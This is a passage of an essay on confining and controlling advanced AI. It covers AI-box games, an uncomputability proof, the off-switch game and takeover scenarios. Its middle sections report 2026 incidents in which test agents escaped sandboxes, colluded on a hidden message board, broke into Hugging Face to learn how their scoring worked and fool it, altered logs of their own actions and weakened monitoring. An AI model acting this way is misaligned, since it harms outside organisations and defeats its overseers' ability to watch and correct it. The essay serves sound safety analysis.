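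It is hard to learn much from these results. Yudkowsky has never published the text of his games, so nobody else can tell whether he won by argument, by emotional pressure or because a gatekeeper found the idea of losing interesting. He says he used no tricks, such as paying his opponent to concede. His gatekeepers had approached him, so they were not a random sample. They risked a modest sum of money, while a real gatekeeper might believe that everyone's life depended on the decision. Even without these problems, three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

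If the players reported the results honestly, the games refute the claim that nobody could persuade a gatekeeper to release the AI. A superintelligence should also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. But developers don't have to give one person the power to release it. The persuasion experiments of 2026 are better evidence of what AI can persuade people to do, because the researchers published their methods. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about Alice, the games test the wrong danger, because the AI can affect the world through her without asking her to release it.

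### Why no program can recognize every harmful program

Developers could replace the gatekeeper with software that inspects each program before the AI runs it and blocks any that would cause harm. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no such software can work perfectly. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

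His result can be proved by contradiction. Suppose someone wrote a program called Halt that always predicted correctly whether a program would stop on a given input. She could use it to write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program, has Halt predict whether that program would stop if given its own text, and then does the opposite of what Halt predicts. Now she gives Contrary its own text. If Halt predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if Halt predicts that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. Halt is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

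Alfonseca and colleagues extend this from stopping to harm:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could tell, for every program and input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Run $T$ in isolation, so that it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs $T$ on $I$ and then, if $T$ ever finishes, does something that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if $T$ stops, and harms nobody if $T$ runs forever.
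5. The verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether $T$ stops:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ stops on } I$$

6. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist either.

For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the gates of a dam if it found one. Mathematicians have suspected since 1742 that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. Until somebody does, nobody can be certain that the program is harmless, even though it has no intelligence and any programmer can read its few lines of code.

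To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world, so the difficult cases are among the things it might do. They also cite Rice's theorem, a more general result from 1953, which shows that no program can reliably detect any non-trivial property of what programs do. So there isn't even a general test for whether a program is superintelligent.

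### What the proof leaves open

The conclusion depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. By their definition, people can contain an AI only if they have a method that blocks it when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. Blocking everything would not count as containment, even though it would prevent harm. So they prove that it is impossible to have a filter that never wrongly allows or wrongly blocks an action.

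A keeper can err on the side of caution by blocking every program he can't prove safe. This would stop the one with the dam, along with many harmless ones, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem is a formal result similar to the safe-but-useless dilemma, since it shows that the keeper has to give up some usefulness to be certain of safety. People disagree about how much he has to give up, which the theorem doesn't show.

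He can also restrict the programs. If every program has to finish within a million steps, he can simulate a million steps and see what happens. Limiting memory also helps in principle. A machine with ten bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states, so if it is still running after 1,024 steps without new input, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Every real computer has limited memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to any of them. But running through all the states is usually impractical, because even 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

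Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard it can be to predict what even tiny programs will do. Busy beavers are programs that write as many marks as possible for their size before stopping. When the paper came out, the best known one with five states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online group of volunteers settled the remaining cases and proved that no five-state program can run longer and then stop. So people may be able to work out whether each program in a restricted class stops, even though no single method works on all programs.

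Engineers already verify some restricted programs, such as software for scheduling trains. Alfonseca and colleagues think this won't help with superintelligence, because an AI that worked on epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in the same way. They may be right, but the keeper can verify the barrier around the AI instead. A program that passes on only "yes" or "no" is very short, and engineers can prove that it does nothing else, whatever is on the other side. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the core of a working operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, behaved as specified. Their proof assumed that the hardware worked as described, so it would not have ruled out unexpected hardware behavior like that of the circuit that turned into a radio.

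The theorem also applies to everyday software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that a superintelligence would be safe in this practical sense. Their doubt is reasonable, but it rests on what a superintelligence might be able and inclined to do, and the proof does little to support it.

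### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Yudkowsky and Soares now find the old debate about keeping AI in a box rather quaint, because developers connect their AIs to the internet as fast as they can. But developers still use sandboxes to train and test models, and some of those sandboxes failed in 2026.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious known case. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Instead, agents communicated with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.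 OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

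OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. This may be partly because the agents that found the board had usually been looking for ways to cheat.

The dilemma about usefulness helps explain why the sandbox had an opening. OpenAI had given the agents a limited connection so that they could install software for their tasks. A completely sealed sandbox would have been safer, but the agents could have done less in it. The incident is therefore strong evidence against the kind of confinement that developers actually use, but weaker evidence against a stricter kind, such as an oracle that can send out only a few bits, because no such system was in use.

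### Other escapes in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in September. Wijk and colleagues also note reports that other companies' agents set up improvised message boards, so this behavior does not seem limited to OpenAI.

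By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notification does not mean that agents broke in. Some cases may have been minor, like the unexpected interactions with US government websites in Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports more serious incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these incidents critical.

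On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and had made only 27 of these cases public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA* reports that the complaint attributes the higher figure to OpenAI's admission to investigators. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reported a company spokesman's reply that most of the cases were minor and had little effect, and that the suit blamed OpenAI alone for a problem all the major developers share. Both sides could be right, because "loss of control" can cover anything from an agent visiting the wrong website to one taking over a server. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the figure without knowing how many of the 80 cases were serious, or how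 many million runs they came from.

These incidents provide a kind of evidence that was missing before. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control only "weakly plausible," mainly because the studies used artificial settings that might not resemble real use. No study scored well for realism. The review also suggested that researchers might never be able to test the most dangerous behaviors both realistically and responsibly. In July, OpenAI accidentally ran something close to such a test against a real company. The result is good evidence that agents outside a laboratory exercise will cheat and break into systems, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would resist being shut down or try to keep power, since most of them were not doing that.

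### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' written reasoning suggests that most of them were trying to pass their test. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

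According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, the agents took less than four hours to find a way of cheating that worked on every task. They could have submitted their answers then, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained their answers, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

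Before METR published its findings, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* called the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. That seems right, except that the agents prioritized getting a passing score over solving the problem.

The attack also looks like a real example of the instrumental goals that Russell and Carlsmith describe. Nobody trained the agents to collect passwords from Hugging Face, but passwords and access were useful for getting a passing score. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others learn about the scoring, which an agent pursuing only its own score would not do. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in other settings, and that behavior may have carried over.

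Many agents recognized that they were doing something wrong. One paused because it reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorization, but it resumed after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. This counts against Brooks's view that a program clever enough to do serious harm would understand the problem and stop. Some agents did call the attack unethical and leave, and a few took steps to prevent the transfer of private data. Training seems to have given the agents scruples, but they abandoned them under pressure from other agents much more often than they acted on them.

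The evidence about deception is mixed. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied considered tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent altered some of those records in small experiments. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scoring and seldom seemed to want to deceive people. But METR examined only one week in July, and that finding may not hold beyond it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that other agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while working on tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

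There are also reasons for caution about that week. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the three relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyze most of them. They did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. An AI's written reasoning may also omit some of what determines its behavior.

### Careless engineering or growing capability

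OpenAI's own account strongly supports the view that carelessness caused the escape. The agents ran without several safeguards that the company applies to the versions it sells. OpenAI later found, in the same kind of test, that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company also had a system that monitored models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on the original tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

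Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or did not act on. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* concludes that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents. The misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic also fit this reading. If this reading is right, developers mostly need to do what they already know how to do.

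OpenAI removed safeguards to find out what the models could do without them, but as California argues in its complaint, removing a model's safeguards is a reason to strengthen the sandbox. Such testing is sensible if someone has checked that the sandbox is secure.

The opposing view is that the agents escaped because they had become more capable. They found and combined several previously unknown flaws, which a less capable model could not have done however careless its developer was. OpenAI mentions an AI from ten years ago that learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored points by going in circles and hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. The agents at Hugging Face had much the same fault, pursuing a score instead of what their designers wanted, but in 2026 the result was a break-in at a real company.

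The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues that developers have to change the training that produces this behavior, and he thinks they don't yet know how. OpenAI's findings support his view that training is the cause. A training run that contributed to the internal model rewarded attempts to probe the limits of the environment, and these attempts became more common during the run. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

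The two explanations are compatible, since carelessness left an opening and capability determined what the agents could do with it. If carelessness was the main cause, escapes should become rare once developers take ordinary precautions. If capability was the main cause, developers will need more and more care just to keep escapes from becoming more common.

A later event favors the second prediction, though not decisively. In August, OpenAI said it had strengthened its sandboxes and now required monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and testing where they used tools. On September 20, an agent again got out of its sandbox during training. The new precautions may have been incomplete, and a single escape is much less serious than an attack by 700 agents. But this escape is harder to explain by OpenAI not knowing there was a problem.

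The number of agents also makes confinement harder than the hundredfold improvement suggests. If a developer runs 20,000 agents and one in 20 would try to break out, there would be 1,000 attempts. Safeguards that cut the rate by a factor of 100 would still leave ten attempts. In July, the main message board started with a message from a single agent, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours.

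## Could people regain control, and what would protect them if not?

When an AI escapes confinement, the obvious remedy is to switch it off. Turing raised this possibility in 1951, and Russell answers that a superintelligence will have already protected the switch. But a designer might be able to give a machine a reason to leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to work out when this would succeed.

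### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot moves first and has three choices about an action it is considering. It can act at once, which covers any way of getting around the person, including disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the person its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot manages a farmer's land. Its only aim is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is. It is thinking of draining a pond, which it believes would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6, because she would gain a field, and −20 with probability 0.4, because her children may love swimming there. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the farmer never makes mistakes, she will allow the plan when it is worth +10 and stop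 it when it is worth −20, so waiting for her decision is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average, more than either alternative.

Waiting helps only because the robot learns something from her decision. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two choices. The robot would then have the same reason to protect itself from her as from a random hazard such as lightning.

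In general, let $U$ be what the action is worth to the person and $\pi(U)$ the probability that she lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person makes no mistakes, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Earlier work had managed only to make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

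### How much human error a machine would tolerate

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the farmer makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20e = 6 - 14e$$

This is better than switching off as long as $e$ is below 3/7, or about 43 percent, so the robot would defer to a farmer who did only slightly better than a coin toss.

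Now suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that draining the pond is a good idea. Acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth $9 - 11e$, so the robot waits only if her error rate, $e$, is below 18 percent. If it is 99 percent sure, it waits only if her error rate is below 2 percent.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Highest error rate it tolerates | What it does above that rate |
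|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% | Drains the pond |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% | Drains the pond |

The last column may matter more than the error rates. If a robot stops trusting the farmer, it turns itself off when it is doubtful, which is safe, but goes ahead without her when it is confident.

Sometimes a machine should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer him an off button. The worry is that a superintelligence might think of adults in much the same way. It could be right about how often adults make mistakes, but they would still have lost control of it.

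A machine also tends to become more confident as it learns what people want. Once it has learned all it can from them, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer to them, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. A designer could make the machine less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

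*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) deals with players who don't see everything, which matters because a superintelligence would usually know more than the person at the switch. If the robot has learned that draining the pond is worth +10, but the farmer knows only the original odds, her sensible choice is to stop it. Unless the robot can show her what it knows, it does better by going ahead, even though she has made no mistake and they want the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the robot could learn about her wishes in other ways, it might disable the switch, investigate, then decide for itself.

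The game's largest assumption is that the robot's only goal is the person's good. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the game gives no reason for such an agent to wait for permission. So the game shows that a machine could have a good reason to accept being switched off, but not that any existing machine has one.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

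A switch also needs someone who knows when to press it, like the owner in Wiener's story of the bottle factory. OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident shows how hard it was to know. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, and another reached the internet on May 26. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the people who later dealt with the problem did not understand what it meant.

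On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the software service they were using as a message board. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service. This erased the board, though the team's leaders did not know how important it was. By July 8 the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in. The next day, the company worked out that its own agents were responsible.

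The Australian case took longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released on November 23. On June 18 in the United States (early on June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get private data from one government agency, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal at another. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching billions of past runs, and emailed the agency on September 10. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here."

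The agency also had delays. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took the portal offline on September 15, five days after the email arrived. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But for most of those three months, nobody at either organization knew there was anything to stop, so an off switch would not have helped them.

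OpenAI has since become much faster at noticing. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that when an agent got out of its sandbox on September 20, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was in that category, staff also missed their deadline.

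### What developers paused and what they resumed

The developers did stop some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses by attacking them. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account of the Hugging Face incident on August 26. Anthropic said on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

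After the September escape, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's improvements had not been enough. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the second pause covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its most advanced models. The pause ended on October 1, after OpenAI upgraded its monitoring and shutdown systems.

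During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden them from its monitors. This result is useful, but it covers only the routes these agents could find.

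The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations have not verified this.

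In late September, OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports a milder explanation from OpenAI, which said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what it had done.

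On November 17, days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI said the new model follows users' directions more closely when it makes documents and spreadsheets. Doing that is much easier than respecting limits on a long, unsupervised task, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI has solved the problem with GPT-6.1.

As of late November 2026, both of OpenAI's pauses are over, and its most capable models are back in training. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every four months, 25 days is around a fifth of the doubling time.

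### Why this may not carry over to more capable systems

People clearly still have more power than present AI systems. OpenAI stopped its agents, quarantined the model behind most of the attack, and cancelled a product it had strong commercial reasons to sell. By Chin and colleagues' requirements for control, OpenAI was bad at sensing problems but good at intervening once it had sensed them. This is close to LeCun's prediction that people will respond to each failure and carry on.

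However, most of the agents weren't trying to stop people from switching them off. An agent trying to avoid an expected pause might have behaved well until it could run on other computers. OpenAI could quarantine the model because the company had the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If an agent copied the weights to a computer in another country, pausing work in OpenAI's data centers wouldn't stop the copy.

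Speed would also matter more. In the two and a half hours after the September alarm, an AI working at fifty times human speed could have done the equivalent of 125 hours of human work, or about three working weeks. OpenAI wants shutdown to eventually be fully automatic in severe cases, which would remove most of the human delay. People would then depend on the automatic system, which did not work in September.

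Monitoring may become less reliable too. OpenAI's current monitors read a model's written reasoning, and in July many agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It also promises to slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough, but to keep that promise it has to recognize when a system isn't safe enough.

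Finally, OpenAI could manage without the systems it paused. It says the work was costly and delayed its research, but hospitals and power supplies were not disrupted. Once AI systems do work that people can no longer do themselves, switching them off could cause a disaster, so people would be much less willing to do it even though they still could.

### Would a reversal be permanent?

Many writers think that if people lost power over AI, they could never get it back. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports this belief among experts who expect superintelligence to escape human control. These experts think that once a superintelligence was pursuing goals incompatible with human interests, people could not regain control and would face extinction or permanent subjugation.

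Extinction is permanent. Subjugation could be too, the argument goes, because an AI in power would lack the weaknesses that bring down human rulers. Dictators grow old, quarrel with their heirs and depend on officers who may change sides, but an AI could run for centuries and staff its government with copies of itself. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years, because digital information can be stored in many places and checked for errors. If the AI kept improving itself, its lead over people would also grow, and it would have good reason to remove any means of resistance they had left.

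The strongest form of the argument is that people's chances of regaining control would shrink over time, because even a small yearly chance would almost certainly be enough eventually if it stayed steady. With a steady 1 percent chance each year, people would have about a 63 percent chance of regaining control within a century. If the chance instead started at 10 percent in the first year and halved every year after that, their chance of ever regaining control would be only about 19 percent, and nearly all of it would come in the first few years.

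Most critics of the claim that an AI takeover would be irreversible doubt that AI would take over at all. Amadori and colleagues describe a large group of experts who expect AI to replace people in much of their work without becoming powerful enough to overturn the political order. A different group expects the first country or company with superintelligence to control it and use it to dominate everyone else. That domination could also be permanent, but people would be in charge, and Amadori and colleagues say it isn't clear that the winner could remain stable.

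Even if AI took power, it might not keep it permanently. The new rulers might be many systems with different goals, and one of them might seek human allies, as Cortés allied with the Aztecs' enemies. They would also need people for some time to run mines and build chips. People with very little power have sometimes won it back, as in Haiti, where enslaved people defeated the French and founded a state in 1804. But the Haitians were at least as intelligent as their masters, greatly outnumbered them, and did the work the colony depended on. Humans would have none of these advantages over a superintelligence that had robots and could make unlimited copies of itself.

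A reversal therefore seems most likely to be permanent if AI systems no longer need people for anything physical. Before then, people might recover from even a serious loss of control. Nobody knows how long AI systems would depend on people in this way, so that dependence is a poor safeguard.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Some people think humans should prepare for a time when they can't control AI, and look for something else to protect them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AIs something like maternal instincts, building on his example of the baby that controls its mother. He thought a superintelligence with such an instinct to care about people would not want to lose it, just as most mothers wouldn't.

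This proposal depends entirely on shaping what the AI wants. A baby can't enforce anything, and its crying works only because its mother already cares. Evolution took millions of years to produce that care, and Hinton admitted he didn't know how engineers could build it. Human mothers also sometimes neglect their babies. The species survives this because there are billions of mothers, but it might not survive neglect by a single superintelligence.

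Another weakness of the comparison is that a good mother raises a child who will one day run his own life, and often hers when she is old, while humanity would always depend on AI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

### Bargaining with AI

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein don't assume that AI will care about people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that humans and a capable AI with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. In this table, which uses invented numbers, each cell gives the people's yearly benefit and then the AI's:

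| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people are peaceful, the AI gets a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If people attack, perhaps by switching the AI off or retraining it to have other goals, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1, although both would prefer peace, which gives each side 3.

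Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to keep the peace, because it gives an AI nothing to gain from dealing with people. Contract and property rights would let AIs and people trade. If trade raised each side's benefit from peace from 3 to 6, and attacking a peaceful partner brought only 5, each side would do better to stay peaceful as long as the other did. Either side would still want to attack if it expected the other to, so these rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

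Peace might last even without trade if the two sides expected to deal with each other for many years. This is the game-theoretic case for coexistence, which political scientists have long made about rival states. A party that attacks today will face retaliation tomorrow, so it gives up years of peace for one good year. But this assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Let $q$ be the probability that the AI's first attack is decisive, so that it gets 5 every year afterward instead of 1. Let $\delta$ be how much it values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. The AI then does at least as well by keeping the peace if

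$$\delta(1-q) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.9, the AI has a reason to stay peaceful as long as $q$ is below about 44 percent. If $q$ is above 50 percent, it does better by attacking, no matter how patient it is. These thresholds come from the invented numbers, but with any similar numbers, the case for coexistence would still weaken as the AI becomes more capable of winning outright.

Trade would help protect people even when the AI was certain to win, provided that it gained more from dealing with them than from taking what they have. Salib and Goldstein can appeal to comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by paying him to type, because an hour of her time is worth more in the operating room. In the same way, an AI that was better at everything could still gain by paying people to do some of the work. But comparative advantage does not determine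 how much people would earn, or whether the AI would gain more by hiring them than by taking their land and electricity. People would have less to offer as AI became able to do their work more cheaply.

Property rights would also give AI systems an independent source of power, which is what made Richard III so much more dangerous to a child king than Mazarin was. An AI with its own bank account could legally rent computers, hire people and pay lobbyists. So bargaining conflicts with confinement, because people who offer an AI property in return for peace give up some of the advantage that makes it want a deal. The trade may be worth making if they can't confine the AI anyway, but otherwise it would be reckless.

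In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman gives other reasons against making AI a legal person. He argues that most legal systems could do this now, but that none has to and none should. Companies consist of people, and courts can usually trace a company's decisions back to them. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Chesterman would rather require developers to keep records, supervise their systems closely and set money aside for harm the systems cause.

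His objection is strong for today's systems, which have done little to show that they would keep a bargain. It doesn't fully answer Salib and Goldstein, whose proposal is about avoiding a war with much more capable AIs rather than compensating accident victims. Chesterman accepts that superintelligence might force lawyers to rethink what law is, and suggests that the question could one day be whether AIs will recognize people under the law. Giving rights to AI would protect people only if the AI chose to respect people's rights.

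### Pets of a kind master

Even if one of these plans works and a superintelligence with complete power over people treats them extremely well, the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the outcome would still be bad. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he argues that people would be like its pets. A well-loved dog has food, company and a warm place to sleep. But its owner decides where it lives, whether it has puppies and when it is put down, and the dog has no recourse if the owner's feelings change.

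Sparrow draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks that being free means not being at another's mercy. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that for Pettit, people are unfree if someone *could* interfere with them arbitrarily, even if no one ever does. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is therefore not free. By the same standard, even a perfectly kind superintelligence would dominate people unless they could effectively challenge and control what it did.

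People often put themselves at others' mercy with safeguards in place. A patient under anesthetic can't stop her surgeon, but she agreed to the operation beforehand, it will be over in a few hours, and a court can punish him if he harms her. Rost argues that safeguards like these assume the governed understand roughly as much as those who govern them. Judges can follow what a surgeon did with help from other surgeons, but people might not be able to follow what a superintelligence did or tell whether it had treated them fairly.

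Rost also points out that the usual safeguards would fail together. A central bank, for instance, has to explain itself to parliament, keep to its legal powers and accept that parliament can change the law. These checks are fairly independent, so if one fails the others may still work. With a superintelligence, every check would depend on people understanding the AI well enough to notice a problem. Rost thinks that better institutions could help limit its powers and keep the system stable, but that the problem of domination needs new theory.

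People who care mainly about welfare may not find this very troubling. If the superintelligence ended poverty and disease, many people would accept being at its mercy, and most would prefer it to extinction. Sparrow's objection gives a reason not to aim for such a world while others are available, though it doesn't show that accepting one would be wrong. The reason is stronger because people who tried such a world and disliked it might be unable to reverse the change.

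It also applies to the robot in the off-switch game. That robot can disable its switch at any time and leaves it alone only because it wants what is best for the farmer. She is safe as long as it keeps wanting this and trusting her judgment, but by Pettit's standard she is already at its mercy. To be free of it, she would need a switch that worked whatever the robot wanted, which would require some way of confining the robot after all.
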